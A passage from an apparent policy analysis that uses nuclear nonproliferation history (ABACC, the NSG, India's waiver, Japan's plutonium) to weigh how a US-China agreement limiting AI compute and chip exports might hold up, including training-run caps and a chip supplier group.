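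Kaplow (2014) argues that where members' restraint depends on the restraint of others, an institution's record of past compliance affects how well they comply later, and finds strong support for this in data on nuclear violations. The first few breaches of a compute agreement would therefore matter even if they were small. If Washington ignored 5,000 undeclared chips in the second year, Beijing and every other member would learn something about how Washington might respond to 50,000. A prompt, proportionate response would protect the agreement's compliance record without ending the agreement.

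### What carries over to AI chips

| What supported restraint | Where it mattered | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by a stronger ally | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | absent; a pledge not to attack inspected sites is a weak substitute |
| A fairly mild rivalry | Brazil and Argentina | absent |
| Dependence on the United States | the countries that Miller found sanctions deterred | partial, shrinking for chips, and mutual in trade |
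| A strong norm against the weapon | most countries without one | none yet against large training runs |
| Little civilian loss from giving it up | Brazil, Argentina, Japan | a tight cap would cost companies business |
| Inspectors from the rival country | Brazil and Argentina | possible, but untested for compute |

The first two conditions matter most, and neither government can create them by careful drafting. The lack of motive makes it especially hard to draw lessons from South America. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) saw almost no reason for any country there to seek nuclear weapons, since the region had been at peace for decades. It is easier to confirm that two countries are not doing something neither much wanted to do than to inspect a technology that both governments consider decisive. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that the agency had needed compatible technical systems, political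 and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. One of them doubted that the model would work elsewhere.

Norms support compute limits less than they support nuclear controls. People have seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but few would consider a training run of 10^26 FLOP wrong, and companies had trained dozens of models above the MIRI draft's limit before anyone proposed it. A norm could develop after an accident or a frightening near miss. Until then, a compute agreement has to rely more on the parties' interests than nuclear agreements do.

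Commercial value may be the largest difference. A country can give up the bomb and keep nuclear power, and India's waiver offered it more nuclear power in return for restraint. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by taking a sample, since most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent and weapons usually need about 90 percent. They can't tell how a chip is used by examining it, because the same cluster can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model. Serving customers also gives a country a good excuse for owning the cluster.

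This favors caps on the size of training runs over caps on chip stocks, at least for keeping a self-sufficient state in the agreement. A limit on runs resembles a limit on enrichment because it forbids the dangerous activity and leaves most commercial use alone. China would therefore give up less each year by staying in. But the chips would remain available for a breakout, much as Japan's plutonium does. The United States tolerates that risk because Japan is an ally, so the example gives little reason to expect the United States or China to be as relaxed about the other's chips.

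### When the former customer becomes a supplier

A state that no longer needs foreign suppliers can start supplying others. When Argentina announced its enrichment plant, it also offered fuel to Latin American customers such as Peru, and the CIA thought Libya might hope to learn some of the secrets. China could likewise undermine limits on third countries by exporting Huawei chips to governments that Washington had refused.

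The NSG dealt with this by admitting the new suppliers. Brazil and Argentina had both resented the group, and in the late 1970s both tried either to get a seat or to weaken its rules, according to Spektor. They joined in the 1990s, and China joined in 2004. The *NSG Public Statement* (2008) on India's waiver lists all three as members and records that the group acted by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the decision.

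A supplier group for AI chips could give Beijing a similar position once China exports chips in volume. China could then help decide which countries may buy advanced chips and on what conditions, including inspected data centers. It would also have its own reasons to enforce those conditions, since, like Washington, it does not want a third country to attempt a breakout. The group would not hold China to its own cap, but it would keep chip leverage useful against the countries most likely to respond to it, which have not started a large AI program and still buy their chips abroad. If Washington waited to offer membership until Huawei had established its own customers, Beijing would have less to gain from accepting common rules.
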